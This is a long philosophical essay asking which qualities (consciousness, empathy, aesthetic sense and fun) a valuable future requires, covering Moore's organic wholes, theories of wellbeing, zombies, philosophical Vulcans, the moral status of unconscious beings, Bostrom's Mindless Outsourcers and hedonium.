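# Consciousness, empathy, aesthetic sense and fun: which qualities a good future needs, and how to decide

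## What it means to call a quality essential to the future

Many people who write about the far future hold that survival alone would not make it good. A civilisation could last for millions of years, settle other stars and know far more than we do, yet its existence could be worth very little because it had lost something that gives life its value. The qualities these writers most often name are consciousness, care for others, a sense of beauty, and fun. Whether they are right is a question in value theory, the philosophical study of what is good and why. Some futurists also treat it as a practical question, because they expect technology to let people redesign minds or build new kinds, and a quality that every human society has had so far might then disappear.

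Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-run future, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or elsewhere, all of them wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, they bargain instead of going to war, and science advances without endangering the world. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) imagined a society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything that exists today, but with no beings whose welfare matters morally. He thought its riches would be useless because there would be "nobody there to benefit".

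Both civilisations are rich and clever, and both might last. Most people would presumably want the common-sense utopia and see no point in the other. What else does a rich, clever, lasting civilisation need for its existence to be good?

### Ends and means

It is good for a city to have hospitals because they heal the sick, and healing may be good because it ends their suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) follows a similar chain, from helping people in need, to satisfying their needs, to their being pleased, and argues that the chain must end at something whose goodness derives from nothing further. Whatever is at the end has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, while the earlier links have instrumental value as means to something else.

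Philosophers more often call the first idea "intrinsic value", and the EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* also calls it "terminal value". "Final value" is more exact. Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1983 that "intrinsic" ought to mean that a thing's value comes from its own nature, and that something might be worth having for its own sake because of its relations to other things. Her example was a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which is good for its own sake partly because of its role in our lives.

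Most of us treat some very complex things only as means. Bostrom's examples are multinational companies and nation states. We generally assume that they have no experiences beyond those of the people in them, and we dissolve them without regret when they stop serving anyone's welfare. If that is the right attitude to a company, complexity alone does not make something valuable for its own sake, and a whole civilisation could in principle be complex yet valuable only as a means.

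The pragmatist John Dewey doubted that the chain of means and ends has a last link. Because the world keeps changing and an end in one context is a means in another, he thought it a mistake to draw up a timeless list of things good in themselves. If he is right, the search for essential qualities can't succeed. But something can be a means and also be good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answering a related doubt, allows that everything with final value may also be useful for something. Friendship is useful, for example, but few people think that is its only value.

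### Three claims inside one word

Someone who calls a quality essential may mean that nothing would have value without it. For example, the greatest library in the galaxy would be worth nothing if no one were conscious. They may also mean that the quality is one large component of value among several, as with music, since a future without music would be much poorer but still worth having. Or they may mean that the quality is valuable only as a means, as when curiosity matters because curious societies find cures. In the strict sense, an essential quality is one without which a future would have little or no value, whatever else it contained. A quality that is valuable only as a means is never essential in this sense, because a substitute would do as well, and a component of value is essential only if almost no value would remain without it.

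In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) distinguished the components of a good thing from the means to it by imagining each of them gone. If the laws of nature were different and a good thing came about without the means it now requires, we would still have the thing we judged good, and its value would be unchanged. But if we took away part of the good thing itself, we would be left with something else, whose value we would have to judge afresh.

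Moore then noticed that a part may have little or no value of its own and still be indispensable to a whole that has a great deal. He thought that being conscious of a beautiful object is very good, but that the object has comparatively little value when no one sees it. Mere consciousness does not seem to have much value either, since it is equally present when we stare at something dull. Suppose the unseen painting is worth 1, bare consciousness 1, and the experience of seeing the painting 50. Removing consciousness from that experience loses 49 units of value, although consciousness by itself was worth only 1. Moore called a whole "organic" when its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. So a person can say that consciousness is necessary for a good future without saying that it is good for its own sake.

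### The subtraction test

The subtraction test is one way to find out which claim fits a given quality. We imagine a future without the quality, keep everything else as similar as possible, including the quality's useful effects, and ask how much value remains. Suppose that care for others keeps the peace. The imagined future without care must then keep the peace in some other way, perhaps through flawless policing, or the test will only measure how bad war is. If this future seems just as good as the original, care was a means to peace, but if it seems worse, care contributed something of its own.

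Moore's better-known method is to ask which things would be good if they existed alone, "in absolute isolation". He used it against people who think that only pleasure is good. They would have to rank a world of pure pleasure above one with slightly less pleasure that also contained knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty, which he found absurd. Imagining a quality removed is the better test here, because bare consciousness may look worthless in isolation even though removing it would be ruinous, as can happen with part of an organic whole.

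One weakness of the test is that removing one quality may alter others. In a civilisation without consciousness, nobody enjoys a joke or feels affection either. Everything of value may be lost, but the test does not show how much of that loss comes from losing consciousness itself and how much from losing the things that depended on it. Stipulating that the other qualities stay the same does not help when they depend on the quality removed.

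The other weakness is that the test relies on intuition, and intuitions about remote cases may be unreliable. Forethought warns that judgements about the value of the future are more open to bias when experience and theory constrain them so little. Moore had already identified one bias, which is that we carry our sense of what is useful into our judgements of value. We dislike false beliefs, for instance, partly because they lead to disappointment. To exclude this bias, he imagined a single person who enjoys beautiful scenery and admirable company for all eternity, all of it an illusion that never disappoints him. Moore still judged that universe greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and the companions exist. There are surely other sources of error that his precaution doesn't address.

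But we cannot do without intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, every theory of what is good for people ultimately rests on reflective judgement, including theories that look more scientific. It is probably sensible to run the test but give its results less weight the stranger the case is.

### The four qualities

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A creature has it if there is something it is like to be that creature. A thermostat registers temperature, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be one. Affect, which some writers call valence, is the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience. Consciousness might exist without affect. One can at least imagine a mind that sees colours and follows arguments while nothing ever feels good or bad to it.

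Empathy is sharing or understanding what another creature feels, and it differs from concern, which is wanting the other to do well. A torturer needs some empathy to know what will hurt, while a taxpayer may vote for famine relief out of concern without feeling anyone's hunger. People who say that a future without empathy would be terrible usually mean concern, or both.

Aesthetic sense is the capacity to perceive and value beauty, and to make things for its sake. In *The Ideal* (1903), a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argued that appreciating beauty requires both perceiving the beautiful qualities and feeling an emotion that suits them. Someone listening to Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would have little worth having if they felt the right emotion but were aware of none of the notes, or if they heard every note but missed all the melodic and harmonic relations between them. A machine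 that sorts pictures by how much people like them might have something like the perception but none of the emotion. Moore ranked personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty as by far the greatest goods we can imagine.

Fun is the enjoyment of an activity for its own sake, and it includes play, challenge and discovery. Boredom, the aversion that drives a creature from repetition to novelty, is closely related to fun. Fun overlaps with pleasure but differs from it. A warm bath is pleasant but not much fun, while a hard game of chess can be fun even through long stretches of discomfort.

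### What makes a life go well

How much these qualities matter depends a good deal on what makes a life good for the one living it, which philosophers call wellbeing. In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted theories of wellbeing into three groups. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* says his division is now standard but argues for a broader classification.

Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. On this view, a good future needs consciousness that can feel pleasure or pain, while concern and beauty matter only to the extent that they produce pleasure or prevent pain. Fun counts as pleasure, but its variety and challenge add nothing unless they make it more pleasant. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you whatever experiences you most wanted, such as writing a great novel, for the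 rest of your life. You would not know that none of it was happening. Many people would refuse to plug in, and conclude that something besides experience matters. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from novels and friendships when they believe these things are worth having for themselves, so people would hold that belief, and be reluctant to plug in, even if hedonism were true. This reply, which also bears on the subtraction test, does not prove hedonism, but it weakens the reluctance as evidence against it.

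According to the preference-satisfaction view, a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Whether a good future needs any of the four qualities then depends on what its inhabitants want. The disappearance of art, for example, would be a loss to people who want it but not to people designed without that desire. Even consciousness is necessary only if an unconscious system cannot have preferences of the kind that count. John Rawls's example of a brilliant mathematician is a test case for this view. She knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her. Others conclude that wanting a thing does not make it good, and that we want things because we already think they are good.

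The objective list view holds that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty, make a life go well whether or not they please. Of the accounts, it gives the strongest support to concern and aesthetic sense, and it can also include play and discovery. On this view, a future that lost them would be worse even if no one in it minded. Critics call the view elitist because it implies that things people neither want nor enjoy are good for them. Some defenders respond with a hybrid view, in which friendship or knowledge benefits a person only when it also brings pleasure or satisfies a desire. If the hybrid requires pleasure, consciousness with affect is a necessary condition of a good life, and the other goods are components of it.

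The choice between these accounts hardly matters for most practical purposes today. Money, health and education help people on all of them, and the goods on the usual lists tend to make people happy. Forethought argues that the accounts agree only because of present circumstances. A civilisation able to design new kinds of minds could fill the world with beings in permanent bliss who have no knowledge, friends or beauty, or with beings who have every wish granted and feel very little. Such a future would be among the best possible on one account and have little value on another.

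### Three published lists

Several writers have tried to identify the qualities a good future needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, named sympathy, boredom and consciousness in 2009. He used "boredom" to mean a desire for a steady supply of new things to learn, valued for its own sake. He thought that losing any one of the three would remove most of the future's expected value, and that aliens who had evolved just these three might be fit to befriend. Bostrom listed activities that people enjoy for their own sake, in a discussion of what evolution might one day eliminate. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, asked what would make him content to see AIs succeed humanity.

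| | Yudkowsky | Bostrom | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Yes | Yes, treated apart from the activities | Yes |
| Care for others | Sympathy | Love, friendship, parenting | Not listed |
| Beauty | Not listed | Art, literature, dancing | Art, including music |
| Fun and discovery | Boredom | Humour, games, sport, sex, food and drink, conversation, philosophy, science | Curiosity, science, philosophy |
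| Other | None | None | Individuality: many distinct minds |

The lists contain different kinds of things. Yudkowsky names dispositions of a mind and Bostrom names things that people do, so a race of sympathetic, conscious, easily bored creatures with no jokes or music would satisfy Yudkowsky's list but miss a good part of Bostrom's. Only Alexander asks for individuality, which is a fact about how a society divides into minds. He also points out that some of his items would arise in the pursuit of almost any goal. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would still study physics to build better paperclip machines. We therefore learn little from the presence of science in a future unless we also know whether anybody there values it for its own sake.

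All three lists are much shorter than the one the philosopher William Frankena drew up in 1973, which includes life, health, truth, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Frankena claimed only that these things have final value, which is far weaker than claiming that the future would be worthless without them. Hardly anyone thinks, for example, that a world would be ruined if its people had no reputations.

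Consciousness is the only quality that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Alexander all explicitly name. Their agreement is not strong evidence that it is essential, since they write for largely the same readers. They also disagree about which other qualities matter as much. Bostrom calls a world without consciousness valueless, but a world of conscious drudges only "radically impoverished". Alexander says that losing consciousness would be "maybe a total loss", but does not describe the loss of art or curiosity that way. Yudkowsky treats sympathy and boredom as equal in importance to consciousness, so in his view a future full of conscious experience could still lose most of its potential value without them.

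## A thriving civilisation in which no one is conscious

Bostrom's "The Mindless Outsourcers" is a story about competition that ends with a civilisation in which no one is conscious. It begins with mind uploading. Technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software then works out how the neurons connect, and a powerful enough computer runs a model of the whole brain. Some people upload themselves and make many copies. Meanwhile, researchers learn to isolate particular abilities within an uploaded mind, which Bostrom calls modules, and to connect modules from different minds.

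Modules that conform to a common standard are more productive because they work better with other modules, so there is pressure to standardise. Where several standards survive, some modules specialise in translating between them. Uploads then start paying for things they used to do themselves. An upload buys time from an arithmetic company to do its accounts. It hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and makes its personal decisions. Some uploads would rather keep their own abilities, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The remaining economy consists of modules and vast colonies of modules, and it may have no place for a mind like ours.

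Consciousness does not disappear at any particular step of this story. Bostrom allows that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient, and he never argues that modules must be unconscious. He points out that we see nothing wrong with erasing computer code, or with a surgeon cutting out the part of a brain that causes epilepsy. He then asks us to imagine a society containing only things whose welfare doesn't count. Whether competition would produce such a society is a separate question from what that society would be worth.

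In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called such a society a Disneyland without children. He considers it worthless because it has no machines that are conscious and have a welfare that matters. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans in itself, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon. His argument seems to be that wealth and technology are good only when they benefit someone, and that only conscious beings can benefit because only they have lives that can go well or badly for them.

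Moore thought a beautiful world better than an ugly one even if no one ever saw either, so he would have made an exception for beauty. But Bostrom's thought is hard to resist for most of what a civilisation produces. A cure for cancer, for example, is no use on a planet without patients. The philosopher Peter Railton similarly argued in 1986 that a universe of stones would contain nothing good or bad, because nothing matters to a stone. However, stones also lack goals, plans and knowledge, which the Outsourcers' society presumably has in abundance. Railton's example suggests that value needs someone to whom things matter, but it doesn't settle whether that someone must be conscious.

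### Zombies on the track

The Outsourcers are also a rather messy subtraction test, because their society loses whole persons along with consciousness, and probably friendship and jokes. Philosophers get a cleaner case by imagining zombies. A philosophical zombie behaves just like a human, and on some versions is a perfect physical copy of one, but has no conscious experience. A zombie civilisation would still have weddings, concerts and books about consciousness.

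In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses zombies to investigate what gives a being moral status. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake when we decide what to do. Its status is full if it matters as much as an ordinary human and in the same way, and partial if it matters at all. Chalmers imagines having to choose whether a runaway trolley hits one conscious human or five zombies. Many people would save the human. If they are right, zombies matter much less than we do and lack full moral status.

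People who would rather save the five zombies can consider a choice between one human and one zombie. If they prefer the human, they think consciousness counts for something, though less than four extra lives. To test whether zombies matter at all, Chalmers considers a choice between saving one conscious chicken and saving a whole planet of zombies, leaving aside any good the zombies might do for others. He is confident about saving the human rather than one zombie, and fairly confident about saving the human rather than five, but he doesn't know what to think about the chicken.

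In practice he would kill the chicken, because he might be wrong about zombies. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a zombie matters as much as a conscious chicken. Saving a thousand zombies is then worth as much, in expectation, as saving one chicken, and a planet could hold billions of zombies.

Chalmers doesn't base these verdicts on a survey. He describes the preference for the human over five zombies as "common although not universal" and reports that people are widely divided about the chicken. That division matters here because a planet of humanoid zombies is more or less an unconscious civilisation. Chalmers is sure that consciousness matters a great deal, but he is not sure that a planet without it is worth less than a chicken. So his trolley cases give stronger support to the claim that consciousness is a very large component of value than to the claim that it is essential.

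Leonard Dung points out in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024) that surgery is much less bad for an anaesthetised patient than for one who feels it. It is bad if a patient who is awake but completely paralysed feels unhappy, whereas we don't have this worry about a patient in a coma. These medical cases are more familiar than trolleys and zombies, and our judgements about them are probably more reliable. But in both comparisons the unconscious patient is spared unpleasant feelings, so these cases can't show that consciousness would matter if it never felt good or bad.

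Charles Siewert imagines an operation that would remove all your experience but leave your behaviour unchanged. Many of us would refuse it. Declan Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, agrees that he would lose something he values, but thinks he would be losing particular experiences, such as the pleasures of eating steak or thinking about philosophy. He concludes that consciousness by itself does him no good, since he would not care whether he spent a permanent coma unconscious or hearing a single monotonous note.

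### Minds that feel nothing good or bad

Chalmers disagrees, and his test case is a creature he calls a philosophical Vulcan. Unlike the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who have feelings but have learned to control them, a philosophical Vulcan sees, hears, thinks and acts consciously but never feels pleasure, pain, joy or grief. No human is known to be like this. The nearest cases include Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear or sadness but has plenty of positive experiences, and people with severe depression who find pleasure hard or impossible to feel. A philosophical Vulcan could still work on a scientific problem for decades, or look after its family, because it judges these things to be important.

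Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He would not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human. If he had to choose between one Vulcan and one human, he would regard their deaths as roughly equal, though the human's prospects of joy or suffering might affect his choice.

Chalmers supports his intuition with an argument. Some people feel only very slight pleasures and pains. If they matter as much as everyone else, it is odd that the tiny step from slight feeling to none should take someone from mattering fully to not mattering at all. If they matter only in proportion to how much they feel, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people who feel more, which he also finds monstrous. Someone who thinks feeling is required for moral status could answer that the last step is not tiny, because it is the step from caring a little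 to not caring. The argument is still awkward for anyone who thinks moral status increases with the amount of feeling.

Robert Wiblin, interviewing Chalmers for 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, shared the intuition that killing Vulcans is bad but did not trust it. He suggested that we may find a mind without feeling so hard to imagine that we give it some feeling anyway. He added that Vulcans might fight back, and that a society that permits violence against them might become violent in general. He then imagined a computer that consciously sees and hears but never thinks, acts or feels anything good or bad. Switching it off did not seem wrong to him, so he suspected that we object to killing Vulcans because they are agents we might have to cooperate with. Chalmers agreed to some extent about the computer. He thinks that sensory experience alone gives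 a being little moral status, and that conscious thought may put it "into a different league".

Wiblin's co-interviewer, Arden Koehler, raised a good objection. She was much more hesitant about killing five Vulcans to save a human than about killing five zombies, yet zombies are also hard to imagine and might also fight back. If practical fears explained the reaction to Vulcans, they should produce the same reaction to zombies. Wiblin answered that people picture zombies as objects and Vulcans as agents, although the two would behave identically. He may be right, but this is a guess about psychology that neither of them tested.

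One can agree with Chalmers about all of this and still not want a Vulcan future. He would refuse to become a Vulcan himself, and he calls their experience greatly impoverished compared with ours. Whether it is wrong to kill a being is a separate question from how good it would be to create many more like it. It is wrong to kill a man whose life is drab, but that is no reason to want a future full of drab lives. A Vulcan civilisation might contain trillions of beings whom it would be terrible to kill and still be much worse than a smaller civilisation with some happiness in it.

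### Which kind of consciousness counts

Sentientism is the view that only conscious beings matter morally for their own sake. Philosophers who hold it disagree about whether every kind of consciousness is enough. Chalmers is inclined to say that any conscious being has at least partial moral status and that a being capable of conscious thought has full status, though he regards neither claim as obvious. Smithies requires a capacity for affect. Luke Roelofs proposes a compromise, motivational sentientism, on which a being must have conscious states that can motivate it. Both a feeling of pleasure and a Vulcan's conscious judgement that science is worth doing would qualify.

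Smithies's own test case is a creature he calls the Blob. It drifts on the ocean floor and has a few sensations and simple thoughts, such as that something nearby is red. It does not want to see red things or avoid them, and it does not care whether it survives. He finds it implausible that anything could be good or bad for the Blob.

| Does it have moral status? | Any consciousness is enough | Consciousness must motivate | Consciousness must include affect |
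|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulcan with projects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blob | Yes | No | No |
| Zombie | No | No | No |

Chalmers is less sure about very simple blobs than about Vulcans. He leans only somewhat towards giving partial moral status to a creature that has nothing except an occasional experience of brightness. But he is fairly confident about creatures that consciously think. He says it would be a very serious wrong to kill a "pure thinker" that has rich thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no senses, feelings or motives. He is therefore reluctant to accept Roelofs's compromise, although he considers it much more tenable than Smithies's view.

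Smithies denies that the Vulcan cases show what Chalmers thinks they show. It would also be monstrous to burn down a rainforest or destroy a great painting to save time on the way to work, and that is not because anything is good or bad for the painting. Such things are morally significant because conscious beings value them. Chalmers replies that we can stipulate that a Vulcan's death would affect no one else who matters, and it would still be about as bad as a human's. That answers the objection as far as the intuition goes, but Smithies also has an argument that starts from what it takes for a life to go well. With some steps simplified, it is this:

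1. A being has moral status only if things can be good or bad for it.
2. Things can be good or bad for a being only if it desires something for its own sake.
3. A desire for something for its own sake always gives the being some reason to pursue it.
4. It gives that reason by disposing the being to feel positively or negatively about what it desires.
5. Vulcans and zombies are not disposed to feel positively or negatively about anything.
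6. So they desire nothing for its own sake, nothing is good or bad for them, and they have no moral status.

The second premise is a version of what philosophers call the resonance constraint. Railton thought an idea of a person's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could leave the person entirely indifferent. The constraint explains why stones and Blobs have no welfare. It is also compatible with most accounts of wellbeing, including objective lists of goods, such as friendship, that a person can hardly have without caring about them.

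Smithies supports the third and fourth premises with an example from Warren Quinn. A man is disposed to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, he gets no pleasure from it, and he would leave a radio alone if he thought it was wired to a bomb. Quinn thought that this disposition alone gave the man no reason to turn on radios. If so, a disposition to bring about some outcome is not enough for a desire in the sense that matters. Smithies thinks the man lacks a feeling of attraction, while Quinn thought he lacked the belief that turning on radios leads to something good. Smithies replies that a belief about value doesn't help unless the believer has good grounds for it, and in that case the grounds supply the reason.

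Chalmers doubts the second premise because he thinks consciousness might be good for a being that has no attitude towards it. But giving up that premise alone would not be enough to support his view of Vulcans. He insists that they have desires, and that their desire to advance science gives them a perfectly good reason to go to the laboratory. Only the fourth premise conflicts with this, so he must reject it, and he does so firmly. A Vulcan scientist is not much like the man with the radios, since she believes that her work is important and can probably say why. Beliefs about value may need grounds, but so do beliefs about mathematics, and philosophers do not usually conclude that mathematics rests on feelings. Neuroscientists also distinguish wanting from liking and argue that each can occur without the other.

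This seems to be a good answer to the fourth premise, but it raises a problem about zombies. If a judgement that science matters can give a Vulcan a reason to act without any feeling, it is unclear why a zombie that goes to the same laboratory and gives the same explanation can't have the same reason. Chalmers is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that zombies have desires of this unfeeling kind. He says only that such desires seem to him enough for moral status in a conscious creature, and that he has no similar intuition about zombies. Smithies objects that an intuition is not an explanation, and that the only good explanation for excluding zombies also excludes Vulcans.

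Chalmers offers a speculative explanation. Consciousness may be what makes things mean something to a being, perhaps by acquainting it directly with some part of reality. On this account, knowledge and friendship can have value for a being only once things mean something to it. Smithies had considered an earlier version of this idea, that all welfare depends on consciousness, and thought it merely restated what needed explaining. I think most readers would agree that Smithies has the stronger argument, but many will find it easier to accept having no explanation than to believe that killing a Vulcan is like destroying a painting.

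### The case for letting the zombies in

Joshua Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* (2024) uses this difficulty to argue for non-necessitarianism, the view that a being can matter morally without being conscious. Shepherd is drawn to both verdicts on Vulcans, and asks what would best explain why they matter, if they do. He doesn't think having many experiences explains it, because it is unclear how experiences that are worthless individually, such as feeling a slight breeze on the arm, could add up to something of value. The best candidate he finds is acquaintance, a kind of direct contact that Bertrand Russell and later philosophers have discussed. Perhaps Vulcans matter because consciousness puts them in direct contact with things of value.

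But a being can also be in contact with things of value by knowing about them. A zombie can apparently know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice was noble, and plan its life accordingly. Shepherd sees no reason why acquaintance with valuable things should give a being moral status if knowledge of them does not. Roelofs argues that a being with moral status must have interests that can motivate it, and that motivation of the relevant sort has to be conscious. Shepherd asks why it must be conscious. Roelofs observes that zombies claim to have feelings they don't have, so anyone who sympathises with them is making a mistake. In reply, Shepherd imagines an unconscious Vulcan that makes no such claims and asks us only to respect its goals and plans. He finds no good reason to respect a conscious Vulcan's plans but not this one's.

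A commenter on *Would you kill a Vulcan to save a shrimp*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had much the same reaction. The commenter would feel bad about lying to a Vulcan or trampling on its plans, but would feel just as bad if the Vulcan were a zombie.

Shepherd's argument should persuade only people who think Vulcans matter. Smithies can accept every step and conclude that neither Vulcans nor zombies matter, which is probably the strongest reply. Shepherd himself finds it somewhat compelling to think of a Vulcan as an interesting machine that we needn't worry about turning off. Chalmers can't reply this way because he thinks Vulcans matter, so he has to show that acquaintance does something for a being that knowledge can't.

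Shelly Kagan argues more directly, using a case that Shepherd also discusses. He imagines a scientist who has captured a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs for its life. Neither robot is sentient. Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to cut the robot open, because both robots are agents with plans and ambitions for their own lives. Uriah Kriegel objects that Kagan fills the story with words like "desperately" and "angry", which encourage us to imagine feelings the robots do not have. Kriegel thinks that without those feelings, the scientist is only rearranging metal plates.

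Kriegel's reply weakens the story more than the theory behind it, since we could retell the story in flat language and still ask whether plans matter. Bostrom's example of multinational companies may be a better objection, since companies also have goals and plans, yet we dissolve them without regret. Kagan could say that a company has no plans apart from those of its staff. That seems right about companies today, but the colonies of modules in the Outsourcers' society have no staff, so he would probably have to count the colonies among that society's inhabitants.

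Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by considering welfare. Nicolas Delon, in *Agential value*, argues that things can have positive or negative valence for a being that is not sentient, and that such a being has moral status. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini start from the standard theories of wellbeing. If a life goes well when its owner gets what it wants, and wanting something is a matter of how a state guides behaviour, then an unconscious system's life can go well. They think there is a significant chance that some existing AI systems have wellbeing for this reason. Smithies's man with the radios is the obvious counterexample. His state also guides his behaviour, but it is hard to believe that every radio he turns on makes his life better.

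Andrew Lee, in *Speciesism & Sentientism* (2022), has a more modest reply to those who say that excluding unconscious beings is a prejudice, like excluding animals. He points out that some non-human animals clearly have interests, while no unconscious thing clearly does. This doesn't prove that unconscious things couldn't have interests, but it means that someone who excludes zombies is not ignoring an obvious victim, as someone who excludes dogs is.

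Whether a being must be conscious to matter morally remains an open question. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration (80,000 Hours, *Andreas Mogensen on what we owe 'philosophical Vulcans' and unconscious beings*, 2025). A conscious sea-floor creature that experiences only faint brightness from the sun might have no claim on us.

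### If consciousness is not what it seems

All these arguments depend on there being a clear fact about who is conscious. In *Ethics without sentience* (2022), François Kammerer denies that consciousness can have the moral role that sentientists give it. He assumes materialism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. Conscious experience does not seem physical from the inside, so materialists have two options. One is strong illusionism, which holds that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, in which case it cannot be what makes anything matter. The other is that consciousness exists and is a physical process, perhaps the broadcasting of information across the brain, but introspection gives us a partly false picture of it.

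Kammerer argues that if introspection misleads us, the word "consciousness" can only refer to whatever physical process accompanies our introspective reports. Other creatures have processes that resemble ours in some respects and not in others, and no further fact determines how close the resemblance must be for a creature to count as conscious. We would have to decide. But it seems unacceptable for a creature's moral status to depend on a decision about how to use a word.

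The Outsourcers' society is the kind of case Kammerer has in mind. Suppose a colony of modules broadcasts information among its parts, much as a brain does, but has no neurons. The colony is conscious if consciousness is broadcasting of any kind, but not if it is broadcasting by neurons. Kammerer's argument implies that there may be no truth about which of these accounts is correct. Bostrom's description of the society as uninhabited would then be neither true nor false.

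Kammerer also has an argument about evidence, which he thinks may be the more serious because it assumes less. We feel certain that pain is bad because we can tell just by attending to it. This belief seems much more secure than other moral beliefs, many of which have turned out to be wrong. Most ancient Greeks, for example, saw nothing wrong with slavery in itself. But if introspection misleads us about what pain is, we have less reason to trust it about whether pain is bad. Kammerer concludes only that we have lost our special reason for being so sure that pain is bad, not that it isn't bad.

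Dung replies that materialists need to accept only limited indeterminacy, and that this much is compatible with moral status. He also sees no reason to expect introspection to be unreliable about value in particular. A witness who gets the make of a car wrong may still be right that it hit someone. Kammerer had anticipated a similar reply and thought that, once we know introspection misleads us, those who still trust it about value need to explain why. In *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), he maintains his position against Dung.

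Chalmers can escape both arguments more easily, because he has long held that consciousness is not reducible to anything physical, and Kammerer accepts that on such a view there may always be a fact about who is conscious. An illusionist might also say that we still have good reason to prevent the process we have been calling pain, even if we were wrong about its nature. But even if Dung's defence succeeds, it doesn't establish what Bostrom needs, because Dung defends only the claim that consciousness is one of the things that matter. That claim is compatible with a zombie civilisation having a great deal of value from other sources.

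Kammerer would base moral concern on desires instead of consciousness. On his view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, and we can find out what animals want by studying their behaviour without first settling what they experience. Desires vary widely in sophistication. He mentions theories on which even bacteria value some states of their surroundings, while people can want something to flourish and also want to go on wanting it. He thinks that more sophisticated desires matter more and that we should not look for a sharp line. If he is right, the Outsourcers' society would probably contain beings that matter morally, but how much they mattered would depend on whether a module's goals were more like a person's or a bacterium's.

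## A future that repeats one perfect experience

An undoubtedly conscious civilisation could still strike most people as a terrible waste if every mind in it had the same wonderful experience over and over. No one would be lonely or in pain, and no one would want anything to change.

This future has two versions. In the first, a mind replays the best hour of its life. A climber, for example, reaches a summit after years of trying. When the hour ends, she forgets it and is back on the last slope, and this repeats for a billion years. In the second, engineers have filled space with hedonium. Carl Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) defines hedonium as computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. A short definition on LessWrong adds that it is uniform and has only limited consciousness. It feels supreme bliss and does nothing else.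 It is also called orgasmium or utilitronium.

Nobody is bored in either version, because the climber never remembers an earlier ascent and hedonium cannot feel boredom. Anyone who objects to these futures therefore has to say that they are worse than a varied one even though nobody in them minds, and a hedonist will ask whom they are worse for.

### The case for hedonium

The argument for building hedonium needs classical utilitarianism as well as hedonism about wellbeing. On classical utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, no matter who feels it or when. Suppose a joule of energy produces a thousand times as much pleasure in hedonium as in a happy human, whose body uses most of its energy for things like keeping warm. Using a joule on the human then forgoes 99.9 per cent of the good it could have done. Hedonium could also use far more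 energy than life on Earth does, because the Sun's output is vastly greater than what that life uses. Shulman concluded that if a civilisation settled the galaxy and put even a modest share of its resources into hedonium, the happiness of ordinary people and animals would be a negligible part of a hedonist's total.

The same would be true of the suffering in dolorium, Shulman's name for hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy. He expects hedonium and dolorium to be about equally efficient. Our worst pains may be stronger than our best pleasures, but he attributes that to evolution, since a deadly injury reduces an animal's expected offspring far more than one sexual act increases them. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. A commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pain should be easier to produce. Shulman replied that evolution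 tied pain to bodily damage, but artificial minds would not need that connection. If he is right, a future with moderately more hedonium than dolorium would be enormously good by hedonist standards.

In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), the philosopher David Pearce says that classical utilitarians seem committed to converting all the matter they can reach, including humans and other animals, into utilitronium, and to sending out self-copying probes to spread it at close to the speed of light. The technology may be thousands of years away, but the delay makes no difference to classical utilitarians because they value future pleasure as much as present pleasure.

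Variety matters to a hedonist only because human nervous systems make pleasures fade with repetition. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) describes rats that stimulate the reward circuitry of their brains through electrodes for days on end, in preference to food, sleep and sex, and apparently never tire of it. If a mind's millionth hour of bliss feels as good as its first, a hedonist sees no reason to offer it anything else. But the rats are weaker evidence of lasting pleasure than they seem, because pressing a lever shows that a rat wants the stimulation, and wanting can occur without liking.

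In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Neil Sinhababu defends the view that only pleasure is good. He argues that we can tell pleasure is good by attending to how it feels, and that no other way of forming moral beliefs is independently reliable. If he is right, nothing supports our conviction that variety is good in itself. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette goes further in her *precis of the feeling of value*, arguing that pleasant and unpleasant experience gives our concepts of good and bad their essential content. Kammerer's doubts about introspection threaten both arguments, but someone who shares those doubts still has to explain how we know that variety is good.

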